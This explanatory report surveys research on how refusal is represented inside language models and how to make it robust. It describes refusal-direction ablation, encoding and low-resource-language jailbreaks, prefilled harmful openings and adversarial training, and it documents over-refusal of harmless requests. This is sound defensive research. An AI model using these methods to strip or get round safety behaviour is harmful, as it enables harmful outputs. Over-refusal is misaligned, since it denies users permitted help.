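# Making refusal robust inside language models, and abstaining on inputs far from the training data

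## What does safety training teach a model, and where can it fail?

Safety training teaches a language model which requests to answer and which to refuse. It follows pretraining, in which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. Pretraining does not reliably produce refusals. According to *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for over-cautious models, OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 gave helpful answers to unsafe prompts, and the company had to train later versions to refuse. Models with safety training often refuse a plainly worded English request but answer it when someone disguises it, writes it in a language with little training text, or mixes several languages. These failures stem partly from the training data and partly from how the model processes a request internally.

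### From a request to a reply

A model splits incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network processes the result, and both add their output to the list. Researchers call the list at a given layer and token an activation. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and its activations each hold 2,560 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces refusals the same way, starting with something like "I cannot help with that" because training made those tokens likely at that point.

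Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to make them likely. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful replies, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix how it computes) to raise the probability of each desired reply. For a request x and a desired reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

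a sum that shrinks as the model gives more probability to each token of the reply, given the request and the tokens before it. For a sense of scale in academic work, Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,700 harmless ones with ordinary answers. Commercial developers use much larger sets and often do not disclose them.

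Preference training instead uses comparisons, in which people or another model judge which of two replies is better. Training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

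*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites experiments in which a small number of safety examples reduced harmful replies without hurting general ability, while too many made models overly defensive. To counter this, developers also include harmless requests that look suspicious. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), the model itself generates four replies to each such request, and one that is not a refusal becomes the training target. The 8-billion-parameter model in that work refused these requests 17.5% of the time, so at least one of the four replies was nearly always usable.

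Fine-tuning and human feedback reward a model's outputs. Coalson and Hong point out that neither constrains the internal structure that produces a refusal, so researchers have to look for that structure after training.

### Directions in activation space

An activation of 2,560 numbers is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow of length one. The usual way to look for a direction connected with refusal is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and average the activations at one layer and one token position, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. If r is the resulting difference and r̂ the same arrow scaled to length one, two interventions follow:

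- addition: x′ = x + r
- ablation: x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

The term r̂·x is the projection of the activation x onto the direction, that is, how far x extends along it.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmful activations average (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0), the horizontal axis. A new harmful request produces the activation (3, 2). Its projection onto the direction is 3×1 + 2×0 = 3, so ablation subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 2). Adding the difference (2, 0) to a harmless request's activation of (1, 2) gives (3, 2), the same activation the harmful request produced. Ablation sets the horizontal value to zero for every input, not to the harmless average of 1. The harmless (1, 2) therefore also becomes (0, 2), and a later layer that relied on the horizontal coordinate can no longer distinguish the two requests.

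A direction that separates two sets of prompts shows only a correlation. Adding the direction to the model's activations, or removing it from them (ablating it), tests whether the model uses it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at every layer and at several token positions. They kept the candidate that best removed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, with little other change in behaviour. In each of 13 open chat models, one direction chosen this way was enough to switch refusal off or on.

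The estimated direction also picks up any other difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful requests come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, the direction may partly encode style or topic. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs that share a sentence template and differ only in the critical phrase. Directions from 64 such pairs changed the behaviour of Qwen3-4B more than directions from unmatched collections did. The harmful prompts are usually also the refused ones, so the difference in means cannot by itself separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes later work that extracts a separate direction for each.

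### Why refusal covers less ground than ability

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of failure, and most later work builds on its account. The first is competing objectives, in which the pressure to follow instructions and continue text fluently can outweigh the pressure to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and styles than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it was never shown a refusal. The paper's clearest example was Base64, a standard encoding for computer data. Large models had evidently learned to read it during pretraining, but safety training probably included few or no examples written in it, so the models understood the encoded request and answered.

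Wei and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, but those rates were measured in 2023. The explanation was also an inference, because the researchers could not inspect the safety data. Still, the prediction they drew from it has held up fairly well. They expected that scale alone would not help, and might hurt, because a larger model can read more formats that the safety data would need to cover.

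Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this with open models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They followed one model family through a published training sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and a final round of reinforcement learning. They measured the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, which is large when a model tells the two apart. This difference grew from 0.55 to 0.80 for plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 for encoded text. More training helped by nearly the same amount in both conditions, so the score for encoded text remained about 0.35 lower.

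### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Papers on this problem often call the troublesome inputs "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data, but the term is unclear unless they specify which training data. A harmful request in Swahili may be ordinary relative to the pretraining data, which usually includes some Swahili, yet unlike anything in the safety training data. That combination is dangerous because the model can answer the request but has had no practice refusing ones like it. A request unlike anything in either dataset is more likely to confuse the model than to get a helpful answer.

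Nobody outside a company can say which inputs are new to its commercial safety classifier, because the training data are vast. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on a restricted set that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, and tested them on those seven. They acknowledge that the test material is not new relative to pretraining, but argue that this matters little because models learn what counts as unsafe mostly from the later stages of training. They also included 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which show that an input can be unfamiliar relative to the restricted set and still be safe.

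### Refusing, abstaining and failing to understand

Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for every case in which a model declines to answer, including when the request is judged harmful. This report uses "refusal" for declining a request because it is judged harmful, and "abstention" for withholding a normal answer because the system cannot judge or answer the input reliably, whether or not it is harmful. For example, a system might abstain when someone asks when *Casino Royale* came out without saying which film, or asks who wrote a novel that does not exist.

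A model's refusals can look alike whether it lacks the knowledge to answer or the request is harmful, and the two kinds of refusal partly overlap inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared them in six models with 213 matched sets of prompts. At the layer where they agreed most, the difference-in-means directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the safety direction was ablated, models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unsupported or otherwise unsuitable for reasons other than safety. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.087 between recognising an unanswerable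 question and refusing on safety grounds.

These figures may conflict less than they seem to. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models declined, so their directions include whatever is involved in declining itself. Detecting that a question has no answer is an earlier step, and models often detect this but answer anyway. If this reading is right, training a model to refuse harmful requests will not automatically teach it to abstain when a question is beyond its knowledge or ability.

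A model's inability to handle a request can also be mistaken for a failure or a success of its safety training. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined 50 replies from an older open model to harmful requests in languages with little training text. In 31 of them, the model only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor providing any help. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that one model refused every request written in a particular alphabet of mathematical symbols, whether harmful or harmless, because it could not read the alphabet.

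### Attack success and over-refusal

The standard measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. This rate depends heavily on how replies are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested the low-resource-language attack on three models and scored the replies twice. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 96.0%. A language model that judged whether each reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Nobody had checked the language model's judgments of these replies against human labels, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either, but the 31 translations show that the keyword figure is far too high.

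An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 1%, the same attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it validly. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

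Even a well-measured rate describes half of the behaviour. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, catches this, and has the mirror-image weakness: a model that answers everything scores perfectly. (Some studies, such as *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), count partial refusals too, which raises the figure.)

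*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they complied harmfully with toxic ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). A sample of 21 models is too small to rule out a moderate correlation. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless requests and complied harmfully with 29.71% of toxic ones, while the rates for Llama-3-8B were 11.12% and 0.30%. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, so refusing many harmless requests evidently does not by itself prevent harmful compliance.

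The second measure is essential when requests come in unfamiliar formats. Zhang and colleagues gave four models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, first in plain text and then in look-alike characters inside a template with a note about the encoding. The table shows the share of requests the models refused.

| Model | Plain text, harmful | Plain text, harmless | Look-alike characters, harmful | Look-alike characters, harmless |
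|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models look safe in the unusual format if only harmful requests are counted, and Mistral looks much safer than it does in plain English. But the harmless column shows that Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones at all. Part of the effect came from the template rather than the characters. On two of the four models, the same template around ordinary text accounted for the loss. These results come from small models and one encoding, and a second encoding gave a different pattern. Still, they show that models can refuse too much outside the range of their safety training, as well as answer too much, as Wei and colleagues described.

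Three proposals aim to make models more dependable under these conditions. The first is to change how the model represents refusal in its activations, by training it to keep refusing when a refusal direction is suppressed or by spreading refusal over several directions. The second is to extend safety training to more languages and to text that mixes them, so that refusal works on more of the kinds of text the model learned from in pretraining. The third is to measure how far an input is from the training data and have the model abstain when that distance is large.

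## How is refusal represented inside current models?

Most research on this question starts from the finding that ablating a single direction in a model's activations can switch refusal off. Later studies have found other directions with the same effect, and a separate signal for harmfulness. They have also found that ablation works less well in some reasoning models.

### One direction that switches refusal off

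In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the tokens that the software inserts after the user's request to mark its end and the start of the reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has written nothing, so this is a natural place to look for a decision about how to reply.

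For the ablation test, the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, then gave the models 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models had refused before. For the addition test, they added the direction at only one layer and gave the models 100 harmless requests. One model then refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The effect varied more across models and prompts than the paper's title suggests. The researchers removed the direction through an equivalent change to the weights and tested the models on another set of 159 harmful requests. Qwen-72B gave harmful answers 78.0% of the time with its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and 79.2% without it. Llama-2-70B did so 62.9% of the time without its system prompt but only 4.4% with it. Something other than this direction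 evidently still kept Llama-2 from giving harmful answers when it had its system prompt.

Nor does the success of one direction mean that a model has only one refusal feature. If researchers ablate the difference in means, r, at the layer it came from, the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations becomes

r − (r̂·r) r̂ = 0,

so the averages coincide, however many features contributed to the gap. If ten separate features all rise on harmful requests, r is the sum of their average changes, and ablating it removes that average change in all ten at once.

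### Cones, and different kinds of refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. Their method starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step so that ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. The resulting directions switched refusal off about as well as the difference in means and did less damage to the model's other performance. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the drop in accuracy was about 40% smaller.

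The researchers then searched for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone consists of several perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N and every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where each combination must itself work as a refusal direction. To check this, they drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller models.

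Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other untouched in the same layer, but later layers process the altered activation and can change the second signal as well. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this whichever direction they ablated. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must not change the cosine similarity between the activation and the other direction at any layer. Several directions nearly passed and still disabled refusal more often than random ones, though each further direction they found was weaker. All the searches used the same target replies, which the researchers had generated with the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

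The refusal direction a researcher finds also depends on which kinds of refusal the prompts cover. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each kind, it uses at least 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that do not. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the directions for general safety refusals and for requests with missing information had a similarity of only 0.13. However, directions found with English prompts largely carry over to other languages.

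Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. The researchers tested them on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of the harmless ones, and adding the direction for crime made it refuse every prompt. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused. For example, the missing-information direction produced short expressions of confusion, while the crime and hate-speech directions produced moral objections.

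A sparse autoencoder offers a possible explanation. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. The researchers listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal. At one middle layer of Gemma, 517 features appeared on all eleven lists. The directions may therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features.

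### Several directions or a real backup?

A model with several refusal directions could be harder to attack, but only if it still refuses after any one of them is ablated. Having several directions does not guarantee this. Suppose a model carries two signals, a and b, which both equal 2 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and it refuses when a + b exceeds 3. Ablating either signal leaves a total of 2, so the model answers the harmful request. The model has a two-dimensional refusal cone, yet ablating any single direction in it stops the refusal. For a direction at angle θ from the a axis, the remaining total is 2 − 2 sin 2θ, which never exceeds 2 when θ is between 0° and 90°.

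Now suppose that the model refuses when either signal exceeds 1. Ablating a leaves b at 2, so the model still refuses, which is what redundancy means. The difference in means is (2, 2) under both rules, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two designs. It measures how far the averages differ, not which rule later layers apply. Ablating the (2, 2) direction sets both signals to zero, so even the redundant model answers. Redundancy therefore offers little protection if someone can remove the signals together. It helps more when, for example, a later layer recomputes one of them from other information.

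The cones do not seem to give refusal a backup, since ablating a single sampled direction is usually enough to disable it. An attacker who knows of a five-dimensional cone has more directions to choose from. The evidence on representationally independent directions is more mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating several of them together disabled refusal more often than ablating one, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Removing one therefore leaves some refusals intact, but this partial redundancy is weak, because ablating the difference-in-means direction alone still produces most of the effect. Coalson and Hong likewise report that suppressing one dominant direction disables refusal despite the others.

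In an informal replication of the original method, ablating a single direction throughout Llama-3.1-8B disabled refusal on at least 97 of 100 harmful requests. The direction came from layer 12 and had the strongest effect in a sweep of all 32 layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a much weaker effect in the same model. Ablating the direction for crime cut Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts from 50% to zero, but Llama's fell only to 42%. The paper suggests that Llama has redundant paths that survived the ablation. A simpler explanation is that the paper's Llama directions, which came from layers 15 and 16, may have been worse choices, though the two experiments also used different prompts.

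The replication then ablated each layer's own direction at that layer, again with 97 successes. Doing the same at every layer except layer 12 gave 98. No single layer was necessary for the attack to work. But this is not evidence that refusal has backups across layers, because leaving layer 12 intact did not restore refusal. Evidence of backups would come from disabling one layer at a time and finding that the model still refused.

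### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares harmful requests that a model answered with harmless requests that it refused, to distinguish recognising harm from deciding to refuse. The difference in means cannot separate the two by itself. The paper studies Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at two positions, the last token of the request and the last of the markers that follow it.

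At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. After the markers that follow the request, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so those same requests now resembled the harmless ones it answered. Removing the markers lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

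The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction after the markers. On Llama-2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. At the best layers, adding the harmfulness direction to Llama-3's activations made it refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. This test alone could not show that the directions do different things, so the researchers designed one in which recognising harm and refusing would require opposite answers.

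Researchers appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, where the correct reply is "No", adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", as expected if that direction makes the model treat the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions are distinct, but it is less clear what the refusal direction represents, since a general push towards negative replies would also leave the reply at "No".

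Separating the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal helps explain why attacks work. Some disguised requests lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Others, which relied on persuasion, sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too, and strengthening the link from recognition to refusal would not fix those cases. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of harmful requests being answered. The models began answering new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal barely changed.

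They used that signal as a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. The internal detector caught 75.0% of the persuasive requests that had succeeded against Qwen2, while Llama Guard caught 17.8%. But it caught only 53.5% of requests inside manipulative templates, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard. A model can contain usable information about harm that doesn't affect its replies, but that information is far from complete.

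### Where refusal sits in the network

Directions describe activations but don't show which weights produce them. To study the weights, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many refusals transferred. Their main pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it derives from, both with 28 layers. They tested 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

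| Weights copied into the untrained model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights of layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLP (multilayer perceptron), the small neural network inside each layer, carried far more of the refusal behaviour here than attention did, and it also brought over most of the over-refusal. The 100 harmless prompts were selected in a similar way, so 33 is not an ordinary over-refusal rate. Part of the difference between the two may come from size, as the MLPs in such models hold many more weights than attention does.

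The case for the middle layers is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most. They chose layers 8–11 first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of harmful prompts. But in two of the searches this block tied with others on refusals, and the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe replies. In the second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, no single block produced more than 2 refusals in 30. On the 100-prompt test, the best block produced 13 refusals and the runner-up, layers 20–23, produced 11. Refusal seems to depend somewhat more on the middle layers of these networks than on the others, but not only on them.

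The blocks also interfere with one another. As the researchers added blocks in the first pair, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the last one. A drop of three prompts could be chance, but refusals also fell at some point in five of the six searches on smaller test sets. Copying weights in shows which ones can bring refusal with them but not how much refusal a model would lose without them, so these counts are little evidence about redundancy.

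Reasoning models may also decide whether to refuse during the chain of thought they write before replying. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 requests, ranging from clearly harmful to borderline. They generated five chains of thought per request and five replies per chain, and scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, scores for the same request varied much less among replies that shared a chain of thought. The decision is therefore not always complete when the model finishes reading the request.

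To find where refusal forms in the chain of thought, researchers cut the chain off after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. They used 32 requests per model whose outcome depended heavily on the chain. In a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two openings that restated the same request in nearly the same words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome emerged gradually. This difference is consistent with how the models were trained, but with only two models it could have other causes.

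Ablating a refusal direction still increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30%. Refusal may be more entangled with general ability in these models, or averaging over a long chain of thought may give a poorer estimate of the direction. These experiments require access to activations or weights, so outsiders cannot run them on the leading commercial models. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer.

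### Safety data and false refusals

Safety training can also change a model's activations in ways that make it refuse harmless requests. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 100,000 examples, varying the share that concerned safety. The model refused 63% of harmless requests from XSTest when none of the examples concerned safety, 84% when 40% did, and 97% when all did. In the middle of the range, the refusal rate fluctuated between 81% and 86%.

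They attribute this to repetitive refusals. In one safety dataset, only 4.8% of the two-token sequences in the replies were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. They then looked for changes in the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They report that more safety data concentrated the variation in fewer directions. The figures they give alongside the refusal rates measure how far one of the main directions had turned from its position in the model without safety data, rather than this concentration. Its cosine similarity to the original fell from 1.0 to 0.85 at 40% safety data and 0.75 at 100%.

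Those figures show only a correlation, and the starting point of 63% is strangely high for a model with no safety examples. Better evidence comes from a training penalty that the researchers designed to discourage concentrated variation in the middle layers. They report that it cut false refusals by 35 percentage points while the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts. But this result comes from one small model, and the penalty may have helped for some other reason.

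Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, put more emphasis on the wording of requests. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts, such as a polite opening or a mention of making a video, and training on refusals can link those parts to refusing too. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep the rest. A Llama-3 model trained only on harmful requests paired with refusals refused every rewrite. When ordinary instructions carried 80% of the weight in training, the model still refused 71% of the rewrites, but only 45% of looser paraphrases that kept less of the original wording. In a related test on Llama-2, the harmless requests that the model refused had activations closer to those of the rewrites than the harmless requests it answered did.

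This account suggests that the problem might be fixed with little data, by training the model to answer the rewrites. The Llama-3 model refused 95.75% of the problems in a school mathematics test when its harmless training examples were about 22,000 general instructions, and 0.99% when they were 248 examples based on the rewrites. The attack success rate on one set of harmful requests, measured by a keyword count, rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. It was 85.71% before any of this training.

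## Can a model be trained to keep refusing when its internal signals are disturbed?

Most attempts to do this use adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. They disturb the model during training in a way that would normally make it answer a harmful request, then adjust its weights so that it refuses anyway. For a harmful request x and a refusal y, they look for weights θ that achieve

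min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in T of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here δ is a disturbance from an allowed set T, and the loss L is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability. The inner step finds the worst disturbance in the set, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite it.

The formula gives no guarantee about disturbances outside T. The model in the earlier example refuses when its two harm signals, a and b, add up to more than 3, and each equals 2 for a harmful request. If researchers train it with a ablated, it might end up refusing when a + 2b exceeds 3. It would then refuse a harmful request with a ablated, because 2b is 4, but still answer one with b ablated, because a is only 2.

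Most of these methods date from 2024. The tests mainly used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which newer models have since replaced.

### Recovering from a harmful opening

The reply itself is the simplest thing to disturb. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models with the pretrained models they came from. They ran each pair over harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

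The safety-trained Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%.

This makes a shortcut available to safety training. If a harmful reply h consists of the tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, its probability is

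p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful reply to zero by making the probability of its first token zero, even if the model would still be certain to continue after that token. If someone else then supplies the first token, the model will complete the harmful reply. Ordinary training data rarely correct this, because people don't write replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Reinforcement learning does little better, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening that the training could penalise.

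Augmented refusal training supplies the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Qi and colleagues minimised the average of

−α log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k) − (1 − α) log p(y′ | x′),

where x′ is a harmless request, y′ is the original model's own reply to it, and α is 0.2. They set k to zero half of the time and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100. They needed only 256 harmful examples to fine-tune Llama-2-7B's chat version.

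Recovery training cut the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model's answer was started with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40 tokens. Both openings were well within the range the model had trained on. The gains were smaller against an automated search for a string of tokens to append to the request. The success rate of that attack fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Such searches usually look for a string that makes the model begin its answer agreeably, which probably explains why recovery training helped at all. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older reference model dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

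The method worked less well in later tests by Coalson and Hong, where it reduced the average success rate of six attacks on Gemma-2-9B only from 47.5% to 39.6%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses preference training in stages to try to affect later parts of the reply. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard direct preference optimisation. Resistance to supplied openings also improved.

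A model may still detect harm deep into a reply but not act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a reply, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The activations at these markers separated harmful from harmless replies far more clearly than those at the reply's own tokens. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and suggests that recovery training may partly teach a model to use a signal it already has.

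### Disturbing the embeddings

Before 2024, adversarial training had done little for language models, partly because finding attacks to train against took so much computation. R2D2, an early method that did improve robustness, searches for actual tokens that break the model's refusal, and each search takes over 2,500 runs of the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead disturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Because these numbers can change by any small amount, a program can follow the gradient to a damaging disturbance in ten steps. The disturbed embeddings need not correspond to any real text.

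Their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, limits how far each token's embedding can move. Within that limit it looks for the δ that makes a particular harmful reply ŷ most likely, then minimises the average of

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′).

The first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful reply less likely, and the third preserves helpful replies to harmless requests. Without something like the third term, a model can score well by refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply's probability approaches zero, so the researchers stop rewarding the model beyond a cut-off.

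CAT and its variants reportedly used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. Training on artificial disturbances largely carried over to attacks made of ordinary text. One such attack, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr-7B model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. But the same attack remained effective against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.

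A variant that uses a preference loss had no failures on Phi-3-mini, but the test included only 40 harmful requests, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%. A control experiment gives stronger support to the idea behind the method. Fine-tuning a Gemma model with the same preference loss but no disturbances did not make it more robust.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the models had partly learned to refuse based on the grammar of a request. The harmful requests in standard datasets are mostly commands, and adversarially trained models tended to refuse commands and answer polite questions. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked whether it could please tell one. This did not show up in general-knowledge benchmarks because they usually omit the chat markers that put a model into its conversational mode. In Coalson and Hong's later tests, CAT raised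 the success rate of the rewriting attack on Llama-2-7B from 11% to 31%.

### Disturbing later layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea to activations inside the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so disturbing them might reach the machinery behind a harmful answer more directly. They treated the model as two functions in sequence, f, which turns text into activations, and g, which turns activations into a reply. Training alternates between two steps:

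- choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ), which makes the harmful reply ŷ likely
- choose the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), which makes the refusal y likely despite δ

They disturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate limit on the size of the disturbance in each, and changed activations only at the tokens of the request. An older form of LAT pushes the model away from the desired reply but not toward a specific harmful one. It did about as well as the targeted form against some attacks and much worse against others.

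Training with disturbances cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 48.8% to 6.8% when the attacker supplied a harmful opening, and from 19.7% to 0.9% when the attacker used an optimised string of tokens. Ordinary refusal training alone cut these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, so the disturbances account for only part of the improvement. The training disturbed the embeddings as well as later layers, and the Llama-3 experiment did not measure the effect of the later layers separately. On Llama-2, which was also tested with embedding training alone, adding latent adversarial training (LAT) gave the best average robustness.

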